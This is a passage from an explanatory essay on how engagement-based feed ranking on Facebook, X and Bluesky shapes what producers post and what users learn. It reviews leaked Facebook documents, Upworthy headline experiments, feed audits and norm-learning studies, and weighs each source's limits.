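The researchers later tested weakening the downstream MSI component for posts on civic and health topics. This reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked to extend it. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced MSI. These tests are better evidence about ranking than any publisher's complaint because they compared what spread under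 different settings. However, they did not measure what producers wrote afterwards.

The best-known detail in the documents is that Facebook gave emoji reactions, including "angry", five times the weight of a like, as *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus 2021) reported in the Washington Post. This weighting began in 2017, the year before the ranking change, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, and one employee warned that it could fill feeds with more controversial than agreeable posts. Facebook's data scientists later confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*.

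Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that reported the cut, considers the episode overblown, because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. That is fair for the platform as a whole, but a party's social media manager cares about which reactions her own posts can get, and an attack on an opponent is more likely to get angry faces than hearts. The cut also removed only a small part of the points a post could get from anger. On the 2018 scale, an angry reaction gave a post five points, while an angry comment could give it thirty.

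Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone publicly denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, about what publishers and parties were posting. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering that claim when he said that people will exploit any such system and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom explained that, for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

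### How the supply can change without persuasion

A party's social media manager can adapt to the ranking formula without knowing it, because she can see how many people each post reached. She can then make more of the kinds of post that reach many people and drop the rest.

Suppose her team begins with equal numbers of positive and negative posts, and each negative post reaches 1.5 times as many people. Every month, the team divides its posts in proportion to the total reach each kind had the month before. Negative posts then make up 60% of its posts after one month, 69% after two, 77% after three and 84% after four. These numbers are invented, but they show that a moderate advantage could produce a shift as large as the Polish party's in under half a year, even if no reader changes their mind and no one on the team becomes angrier.

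Other producers may refuse to adapt. If they lose their audience and quit, the supply of posts still changes, because the remaining accounts are the ones whose posts suit the ranking. New accounts looking for a successful model to imitate will mostly find those.

Clementson (2026) builds a general argument on this mechanism in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". It favours some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. He accepts that evidence of direct persuasion is mixed, since experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no measurable change in several political attitudes, while a later one on X found some. He agrees that researchers should keep studying persuasion, but argues that a weak short-term effect on individual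 readers is compatible with a serious effect on the whole system.

If he is right, the usual experiment will miss much of what ranking does. When researchers give some users a chronological feed for three months, publishers still get most of their reach from everybody else's ranked feeds, so they have little reason to write differently. Both groups see posts from the same supply, so comparing them can't show how ranking has changed that supply.

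A better test would change the ranking for a whole country or language community and then count what its producers post. Facebook made a similar test possible when it introduced ranking changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, before considering them more widely. Researchers could check whether posts by parties and publishers changed differently there after the new rankings than in similar countries. They would have to allow for the political crises that may have led Facebook to choose those countries.

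### Survey evidence on audiences

Economists have looked for effects of the 2018 change on the public. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) begins with a model of a platform that ranks news items by points. An item earns one point for a click and 1 + η points for a click followed by a like or share, where η (eta) is the extra weight the platform puts on likes and shares. In the model, people with more extreme views are more likely to like or share what they read.

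For example, if 5% of readers share a moderate item and 30% share an extreme one, the moderate item averages 1 + 0.05η points per click and the extreme item 1 + 0.3η. These averages are equal when η is 0, but they are 1.2 and 2.2 when η is 4, and 2.45 and 9.7 when η is 29. Items in higher positions get more clicks and therefore more points, so an early lead tends to grow.

The model leaves out producers by keeping the mix of available items fixed. Ranking can therefore make what people read more extreme even if no publisher changes what it produces, and this effect would be in addition to any change in supply.

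Germano and colleagues then use surveys taken before and after the change. In Italy they compare people who form their opinions through the internet with people who don't, and in the United States they compare Facebook users with non-users. They conclude that the change contributed to more extreme political views and more affective polarization (dislike of the opposing political side).

The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the ranking change. Italy held a general election in March 2018, two months after the change, and the campaign may have affected people who follow politics online differently from those who don't. The result comes from neither Facebook nor the parties, so it usefully adds to the leaked documents. But it can't show whether audiences changed because producers made different posts or because ranking brought different posts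 to the top.

### What the Upworthy experiments measured

An earlier change to Facebook's ranking shows how closely a publisher can depend on one measure. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) describes what happened to Upworthy, a site known for long, chatty headlines that withheld a story's main point. In 2013 Facebook favoured posts that got many clicks, and Upworthy's filled people's feeds. When Facebook began to prioritize likes, shares, comments and the time people spent paying attention, Upworthy's posts became less visible and its business faltered.

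Upworthy also left an unusually good record of what makes people click. For each story, it showed visitors different headlines at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed the 12,448 of 22,743 such experiments that met criteria they had set in advance. The 53,699 headlines in these experiments received about 2.8 million clicks from more than 205 million displays.

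In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about three clicks for every 10,000 times Upworthy displayed the headline. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so keener readers can't explain the difference. But the headlines also differed in other ways, and Robertson and colleagues could adjust for only some of these, such as length and complexity. In one experiment, all four headlines contained a negative word, yet their click rates ranged from 0.60% to 1.10%. According to Nickl and colleagues, *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) also found a link between negativity and clicks in Upworthy's archive.

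An advantage of 2.3% is small next to the 50% in the earlier worked example, where hostile posts went from 10% to 46% of the total in five rounds of copying. If writers copied headlines in proportion to clicks, a trait with a 2.3% advantage would need about 89 rounds to spread that far. That would take three months if a newsroom revised its style every day, and more than seven years if it did so once a month.

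Real newsrooms don't follow clicks so strictly. Upworthy's test headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, although negative words drew more clicks. Click rates fell as the site got older, which Robertson and colleagues take to mean that its style worked best while it was new. Producers who adopt a successful formula may see its advantage shrink as readers get used to it.

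These experiments measured clicks on Upworthy's own site, but sharing also matters on a feed. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports that negativity helps articles get shared too. In the study that Acerbi cites, however, BBC readers read bad news the most but did not share it the most. How much negativity helps may therefore depend on the outlet and its audience.

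### Two decades of headlines

If producers adapt to what gets attention online, their output should shift toward it over time. Nickl and colleagues looked for this shift in about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC News Australia, starting in 2000. The other 30 million came from news websites in 20 countries, starting in 2010. Software classified each headline as positive, negative or neutral and recorded features such as its length and grammar.

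Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word per year, or around five words over two decades, and became more negative and less positive. Verbs, pronouns and words such as "why" and "what" became more common. These changes made news headlines more like Upworthy's. In 2000, about half of the New York Times's headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but this form has since become much rarer.

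Nickl and colleagues found that headlines also grew more negative within individual sections of the New York Times, so the trend doesn't seem to come simply from newspapers covering grimmer subjects. The titles of scientific preprints, by contrast, became more positive. Outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality differed little, but negative headlines increased more at right-leaning outlets than at others.

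The timing makes it hard to blame feeds for the whole trend, because the first set of headlines begins four years before Facebook existed. But the study fits a single slope to each set, so its regressions don't show when negativity began to rise or whether it rose faster once platforms ranked their feeds. The use of full-sentence headlines does appear to turn in 2018, the year of Facebook's change, rising in the larger collection until then and falling afterwards. However, the sites in that collection vary from year to year, and full-sentence headlines kept increasing among the outlets it covered consistently.

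Several other things changed over the same period. Headlines can be longer online because they don't use up expensive paper. Newspapers can test headlines on their own websites, as the New York Times does, and would have reason to do so even without social media. Writers also imitate each other and sometimes misjudge their readers. In one study that Nickl and colleagues cite, journalists who rewrote headlines for an online audience made them longer, but this didn't bring more clicks. Any single feature could have spread through random copying, but Nickl and colleagues think adaptation is more likely because so many features linked to clicks increased together. They don't claim to know which pressure was responsible.

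Newsrooms were saying "if it bleeds, it leads" long before anyone ranked a feed. Ranking can therefore only have added to an existing preference for bad news, and we can't tell from the headline data how much it added. The Polish party reported a faster change, from 50% to 80% negative posts in little more than a year. A gradual drift in the language of news is unlikely to have produced so large a jump. Counting the party's negative and positive posts from 2017 to 2019 would show whether the jump happened and whether it began before Facebook changed its ranking.

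## What X's ranking amplifies and what its users say they value

Headline archives reflect both ranking and everything else that changed in newsrooms over twenty years. An audit can isolate the effect of ranking by comparing a person's ranked feed with the chronological feed they would have seen at the same moment. Users in two audits of X also reported what they want or value, so we can check whether people welcome the posts that gain exposure from ranking.

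### Two timelines from the same moment

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

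Participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how far left or right it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

That last question matters because a chronological feed controls only for whom people follow. Someone might follow a politician for her furious tweets and have no interest in the ones about road repairs, but Twitter had no setting for following only the furious ones. A ranking that put those first would show him what he wanted. Unless auditors asked him, they couldn't distinguish it from a ranking that exploits a weakness.

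Tweets in the ranked timelines were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 77%. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the opposing side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They made readers feel angrier, but also slightly happier. They also made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and a little better about their own (by 0.08). GPT-4, a language model, separately judged the tweet authors' emotions and hostility, with similar results.

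Some of this may come from the baseline, a feed of only the ten newest tweets. An earlier version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) lists the accounts that gained and lost most from ranking. Elon Musk gained 1,236 places among the top ten tweets and the next account 144, while Reuters lost 518 and the New York Times 394. A news agency that posts every few minutes can fill much of the baseline feed, so almost any ranking would push it down. If agencies also write more calmly than the people who replace them, the feed will get angrier even if the ranking doesn't favor anger.

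Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. Both differences are small. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, even though it gave them political tweets that they wanted less.

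The participants came from an online crowd-working site and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a large national election survey. The main political effects still appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

### A timeline built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the roughly twenty tweets they had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to see them. The timeline contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

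This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, which many people would regret. Hostility towards the reader's own side therefore fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. A liberal, for example, would see fewer conservatives attacking liberals but about as many liberals attacking conservatives. The new timeline did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-ranked one.

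A feed that gives people what they ask for may make it harder for them to hear the other side. The test can't show how large this effect would be on a real platform, because its feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them to choose from.

The drawback may also be avoidable. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, so Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side. The researchers also cite work on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference *reduced* how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. Perhaps, on reflection, people try to overcome racial preferences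 but feel no need to overcome political ones.

### Schwartz's values and the For You feed

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users about their values in general, because people may not want posts about values they hold dear and may enjoy posts about values they reject. The study used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts basic human values by the motives behind them. In this theory, some values are compatible and others conflict. Someone who cares a great deal about tradition, for instance, will tend to care less about novelty.

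The theory's current version has 19 values in four clusters, which form two broader groups. A positive number in the table means that X's ranking favoured posts that expressed that cluster's values.

| Cluster | Broader group | Examples | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Collectivist | Tradition, obeying rules, a secure society | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Individualist | Thinking for oneself, novelty | +0.034 |
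| Self-enhancement | Individualist | Achievement, power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Collectivist | Caring, dependability, protecting nature | −0.054 |

"Conservation" here means preserving customs and social order, which a post calling for more police would express. A post about saving a forest would instead express self-transcendence.

The figures come from 715 American users of X, whom the researchers matched to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected each person's For You feed, which X ranks, and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values in each post. The researchers then estimated how the values in a followed account's post were related to whether X promoted that post into the For You feed. This method holds people's choice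 of accounts constant, but it leaves out the posts X adds from accounts they don't follow.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool for re-ranking feeds by Schwartz's values and raises the possibility that engagement favours certain individualistic ones. In the audit, posts with individualist values gained slightly more on average, but the largest gain went to conservation, which is collectivist.

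### Reading the correlations

Epstein and colleagues compared the order of importance that each person gave the values with how strongly ranking amplified each one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n values and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a value's positions in the two orders.

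Suppose a person ranks five values in the order caring, independence, security, tradition, achievement, while a feed amplifies them in the order security, independence, achievement, tradition, caring. Caring moves four places, security and achievement move two places each, and the other two don't move. The sum of the squared differences is 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 144/120, or −0.2. A weak negative correlation can therefore come mainly from the feed ranking the person's top value last.

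The average correlation in the audit was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). By contrast, people's own values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed. Unlike the other results, this correlation did not differ by party.

| What the researchers compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
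| The same, in the replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values that users thought ranking amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The preregistered replication confirmed the gap between the parties and the negative result for Democrats. For Republicans, the result changed from slightly negative to slightly positive, so the safest reading is that there was little alignment or conflict between the ranking and their values.

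A negative correlation for amplification describes how the For You feed differs from the posts of followed accounts, and those posts matched people's values fairly well. It doesn't mean that the feed mostly shows people values they reject. If 60% of followed accounts' posts expressed caring and 50% of the same accounts' posts in the For You feed did, caring would count as demoted while still appearing in half of them. The title of *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, a university institute that helped fund the research, therefore overstates the evidence.

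### Why replies might matter so much

People follow, like and repost in line with their values, yet the ranking that learns from their behaviour favours posts that conflict with those values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the difference. Earlier research found a "confrontation effect", in which people engage more with posts that clash with their ideology. A Democrat might see a post she finds appalling and reply to say so. X's model then predicts more replies from her to similar posts and ranks them higher, and her replies to those reinforce the pattern.

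Only 6.8% of the recorded reactions were replies, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the model predicted likes, reposts and replies in the same proportions in which people made them, every 100 reactions would include 6.8 replies, worth about 92 points at 13.5 points each. The other 93.2 reactions would be worth between about 47 points, if all were likes, and 93, if all were reposts. Replies would then supply between about half and two-thirds of the points from these three reactions.

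Outsiders can't tell, however, whether those weights still applied in autumn 2024. The behavioural evidence is also thin, consisting of 961 reactions from 149 people. About 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, which the researchers divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test and more data.

In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein mentions another possible explanation for the party gap, which is that X may have more right-wing content. The audit offers some support for this, since likes, reposts and replies from X users as a whole went to posts expressing values closer to those of Republican users. A ranking that favoured generally popular posts could then fit Democrats' values worse even if Democrats never replied to anything.

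The table above shows that likes and reposts, which made up most of the reactions, went to posts that matched people's values. Only replies departed from this pattern, and on average they were slightly negative for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans. Stanford HAI's article therefore goes too far when it also says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

### X's reply

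Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged on 18 August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that the company had known this. But he said the finding was "no longer true". The month before, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

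The August code release supports part of this, but Hutchinson says the bonus for mutual followers adds 15 to a reply weight of about 5. A predicted reply to a friend would then count about four times as much as before, not fifteen times. The bonus could lift friends' posts above a stranger's provocative post without lowering that post's score.

The claim about ragebait is harder to assess because Bier gave no figures or definition with it, and no outside group appears to have published a test. X did not respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes its reporter's feed as an endless run of right-leaning trolls, but one person's feed is not a test. Repeating the audit on the current ranking would settle the matter. The correlations from 2024 would still describe the feed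 people had then, whatever the new audit found.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People often do more of something than they would like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

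Their mathematical model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It looks ahead, and it knows that the impulsive self will sometimes take over. The model needs four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
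- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulsive self.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the user stays for another p/(1 − p) items out of impulse. The net benefit of a session is the value of the wanted items minus W for every item, wanted or not:

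benefit = v̄/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

Suppose v̄ is 1.5 and W is 1, and the platform tries two changes. One makes items more tempting by raising p from 0.5 to 0.8. The other makes people want more of them on reflection by raising q from 0.9 to about 0.923.

| Version of the feed | Wanted items | Impulsive extras | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
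| More tempting | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 11 items to 14. A platform that measures only session length would rate them equally, although one cuts the user's benefit by three-quarters and the other increases it. If the platform kept making the feed more tempting, the benefit would reach zero when p was about 0.83. Beyond that point, the reflective self would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some people delete their accounts when they are using them most.

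In the model, the harm comes from treating behaviour as a direct record of what people want. It doesn't depend on greed or advertising, because the platform's only goal is to make its users happy.

The model fits endless scrolling better than it fits angry replies. Writing a reply takes more effort than pressing "like", and a person may decide after careful thought that a bad argument deserves an answer. If the platform counts her reply as a sign that she wants more bad arguments, ranking by engagement can show her posts she doesn't want, even if she has perfect self-control.

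### Should a platform believe what people do or what they say?

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour, or "revealed preference", over what people say they want. A person can tell a survey that she wants balanced reporting, which makes her look thoughtful and requires no sacrifice, and then spend the evening on celebrity gossip. Behaviour does require a sacrifice, since time spent on one app can't be spent on anything else. Behavioural data is also far more plentiful than survey answers, and people produce it without wondering what a researcher hopes to hear.

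The design of Milli and colleagues' survey gives this objection some force. Participants judged how angry and hostile a political tweet was before saying whether they wanted it. Those questions may have led them to disapprove of tweets that they would normally have read with some pleasure. The ranked timelines contained more hostile tweets, so this effect would have lowered their ratings more.

But behaviour can also support what people say they value. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes research comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Milli and colleagues also report a workshop of 18 experts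 from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help keep users, which would be surprising if those answers were empty talk.

People's stated preference between chronological and algorithmic feeds varies with how much they use social media. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

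Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. A defender of revealed preference could say instead that the people who know these feeds best like them best. It's also possible that people who already liked such feeds became heavy users. A single poll can't separate these explanations.

Preferences also vary by age. In an earlier YouGov survey, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In March 2023, before that survey, only 38% of adults under 30 had chosen the algorithm. Young people may have come to like ranked feeds between the two surveys, though some of the under-30s in the second were too young to take part in the first.

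Users' stated preferences also depend on how the question is worded. Americans prefer chronological order when asked about feeds in general. But when Milli and colleagues asked about particular tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked ones, except on politics. A person can dislike the idea of an algorithm choosing for her and still like most of its choices. A platform that wanted to follow stated preferences would have to choose between these answers, and a general preference for chronological feeds is weak evidence of which political posts people want.

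### Seeing a value and adopting it

Together, the audits provide good evidence for the first premise of the selection argument on X in 2023 and 2024, because ranking changed which emotions and values people encountered. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone adopted those values.

A user who replies to a post about obeying authority by calling it nonsense has rejected it, but her reply may still lead X to show her more posts like it. An audit of her feed would then record amplification, even though she had not adopted the value and no cultural selection had occurred.

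The exposure might even strengthen her values, since she has to put her reasons into words and defend them in public. Milli and colleagues' results are more consistent with this than with conversion. After reading ranked tweets, people felt better about their own side and worse about the other. But they reported these feelings immediately after each tweet, and the feelings may have faded by the next day.

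An audit also can't show how ranking has changed the supply of posts, and neither can an experiment that gives some users a chronological feed. If people found the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations, the chronological feed already reflects some of the effects of ranking, and the audit misses those too.

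## Experiments on how ranked feeds teach norms and outrage

X's ranking showed people angrier posts than a chronological feed did, but people don't necessarily learn from the anger they see. To find out what they learn, psychologists have followed Twitter users over time and shown volunteers invented feeds, focusing mostly on moral outrage. Researchers have also used experiments and models to test whether popularity speeds up cultural change.

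### Perceiving, following and holding a norm

When the office newcomer from the earlier example concludes that her colleagues answer messages in the evening, she perceives a norm, rightly or wrongly. If she starts answering in the evening too, she follows it. She holds the norm only if she thinks people ought to answer in the evening and would think less of a colleague who waited until morning.

She can follow the norm without holding it, for instance if she resents the custom but thinks her boss expects it. If all her colleagues feel the same way and each assumes the others approve, the custom can survive even though nobody believes in it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

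The argument about values needs people to hold new norms, and a count of posts can show only that they follow them.

### Likes for outrage on Twitter

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) proposed that people learn to express outrage through two processes. In reinforcement learning, people express outrage again because it earned them likes and shares. In norm learning, they match what they see others in their network post, even if nobody rewards them for it.

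The researchers counted a tweet as outrage if its author responded to a perceived moral wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. They trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets, and it classified 75% of tweets correctly. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane.

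When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. The analysis controlled for each user's number of tweets, number of followers, outrage over the previous week and feedback on other tweets. Likes and shares for negative tweets in general had a weaker effect in the Kavanaugh group and none in the United group.

The effect is small. Someone who would have posted 100 outraged tweets would post 102 or 103. Brady and colleagues point out that politicians and others with many followers can see much larger jumps in feedback. If each doubling had the same effect, a rise from 5 reactions to 5,120 would predict 22 to 34% more outrage the next day. But feedback mattered less to people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

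The data can't prove that likes caused the outrage. A scandal that lasts two days could bring someone likes on the first day and give her more to be angry about on the second. Brady and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for events that affected all users on a given day, but that adjustment wouldn't account for a quarrel within one community.

The evidence for norm learning on Twitter is less direct. The researchers used a network's ideological extremity as a stand-in for the outrage in it, because it was impractical to analyse every tweet by more than 27 million accounts. People in more extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for their own ideology, and feedback changed their behaviour less. Someone who can see from her feed that outrage is normal may not need likes to learn this. However, outraged people may also choose to follow extreme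 accounts.

These tests concern likes and shares, not ranking. Ranking could strengthen the effect because it affects how many people see an outraged tweet and can like it. In the Price equation, this would mostly count as alteration, as with the political parties' posts after Facebook's 2018 change.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found signs of reward learning in four large online datasets. In an accompanying experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting. This supports the idea that likes affect how often people post, but doesn't show that they change what people post.

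### Choosing tweets for an invented network

Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, each with 120 participants. They told participants that they had joined a new network and should learn what its members liked. Each person scrolled through twelve political tweets. One group saw nine that expressed outrage, with about ten times as many likes as the three calm ones. The other group saw only calm tweets.

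Then, in each of thirty rounds, participants chose between an outraged tweet and a calm one on the same topic, posted their choice and saw how many likes it got. More likes could earn them a bonus. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average in both groups.

Before receiving any likes, participants who had seen the outraged feed chose outrage over calm about 83% of the time (odds of 4.94 to 1), while those who had seen the calm feed chose outrage about 37% of the time (odds of 1.73 to 1 in favor of calm). This second group then learned from the likes to choose outrage. Their odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.10. If that is the rise per choice, as the design suggests, about 90% would have chosen outrage by the thirtieth choice. The odds rose more slowly in the group that had already seen outrage rewarded.

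The second experiment rewarded whichever kind of tweet was normal in each network, and participants learned from likes to choose calm tweets as well as outraged ones. Likes therefore don't inherently favour outrage, and a community that rewarded calm could use them to teach it.

The instructions and the bonus make it hard to draw conclusions about values, because a participant who chose outrage may just have worked out what would earn money. The experiments are good evidence that people can infer a norm from a dozen posts and follow it when they have a reason to. The researchers limit their conclusions to the expression of outrage, but they raise the possibility that platforms lead people to express more outrage than they feel, which could make everyone think their peers are angrier than those peers really are.

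At least some of the outrage seems to be real. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* measured how angry, disgusted and repulsed people felt, and found that the same person reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when using Twitter than when not using it. But the study didn't isolate the effect of Twitter's ranking, and people may open the app because they are already angry.

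### A misleading sample of the group

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four preregistered studies, with 7,295 participants, that added ranking to a simulated social media site. The ranking algorithms gave weight to both passive engagement, which usually means looking at a post, and active engagement, such as liking it. The paper reports that these algorithms amplified political posts that took the side of the reader's own group and used moral and emotional language. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were.

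A reader can make this mistake by treating a ranked feed as a fair sample. Suppose that 16 of a group's 100 posts use moral and emotional language, and the feed shows 20 posts, including 8 of those 16. The reader sees such language in 40% of posts and, without misreading any of them, may conclude that the group uses it two and a half times as often as it does.

Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) explain why ranking would select these posts. People are biased towards learning from information that is prestigious, moral or emotional, or that concerns their own group. Algorithms that maximize engagement exploit this bias, so people see more of what draws their attention and form a less accurate picture of one another.

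In the simulated feeds, participants' mistaken picture of the group statistically accounted for part of their intention to post more moral and emotional content. The researchers controlled the feed but not what each participant concluded from it, so this link could have another cause. A feed full of moral language might separately make people keener to join in and more likely to think that everyone talks that way. Participants also reported only what they intended to post, which may differ from what they would post under their own names.

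The studies also tested a bridging algorithm, which favours posts that people in different groups approve of. It reduced moral and emotional content, but participants then underestimated how normal some of it was in their group.

Ranking may also distort people's beliefs about other things. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen in which personalized engagement ranking tended to produce less consensus and less accurate beliefs. Participants still viewed these feeds positively, so asking them whether they were satisfied would not have revealed the problem.

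### Do invented feeds exaggerate the effect?

An invented feed could exaggerate how easily people learn norms and how readily they follow them. Participants join a network of strangers and have only twelve tweets from which to infer its norms. A real user has known some of her followers for years and may have to face them after insulting someone. Payment for likes also makes participants try harder to please.

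But it could also understate the effect. Participants have little reason to care what strangers think of them, and a short experiment can't reproduce years of daily exposure. Only a field experiment can show how these differences balance out.

Brady and another team ran an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the team recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. It randomly assigned each participant an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users, and surveyed them weekly.

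The engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% presumably describes outrage. People with the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the opposing party, and overestimated how hostile it was. Ranking can thus change how real users perceive the people they chose to follow.

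According to Kellogg Insight, people with the engagement-ranked feed saw more toxic posts, yet thought their network was less tolerant of them than it really was. Brady suggests that they also saw other users object, and took the fighting as a sign of disapproval. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the opposite, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but also says that the result went in an unexpected direction. The researchers had expected exposure to make toxicity seem more acceptable, so Kellogg Insight's version is more likely to be right.

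The Bluesky result concerns how acceptable people thought toxic posts were, while the simulated feeds measured how normal it seemed to post moral and emotional content, so the findings are compatible. Someone reading a feed may conclude both that people on the platform constantly insult each other and that most of them dislike it. But the Bluesky result is evidence against the assumption that seeing more of a behaviour always makes people think others approve of it.

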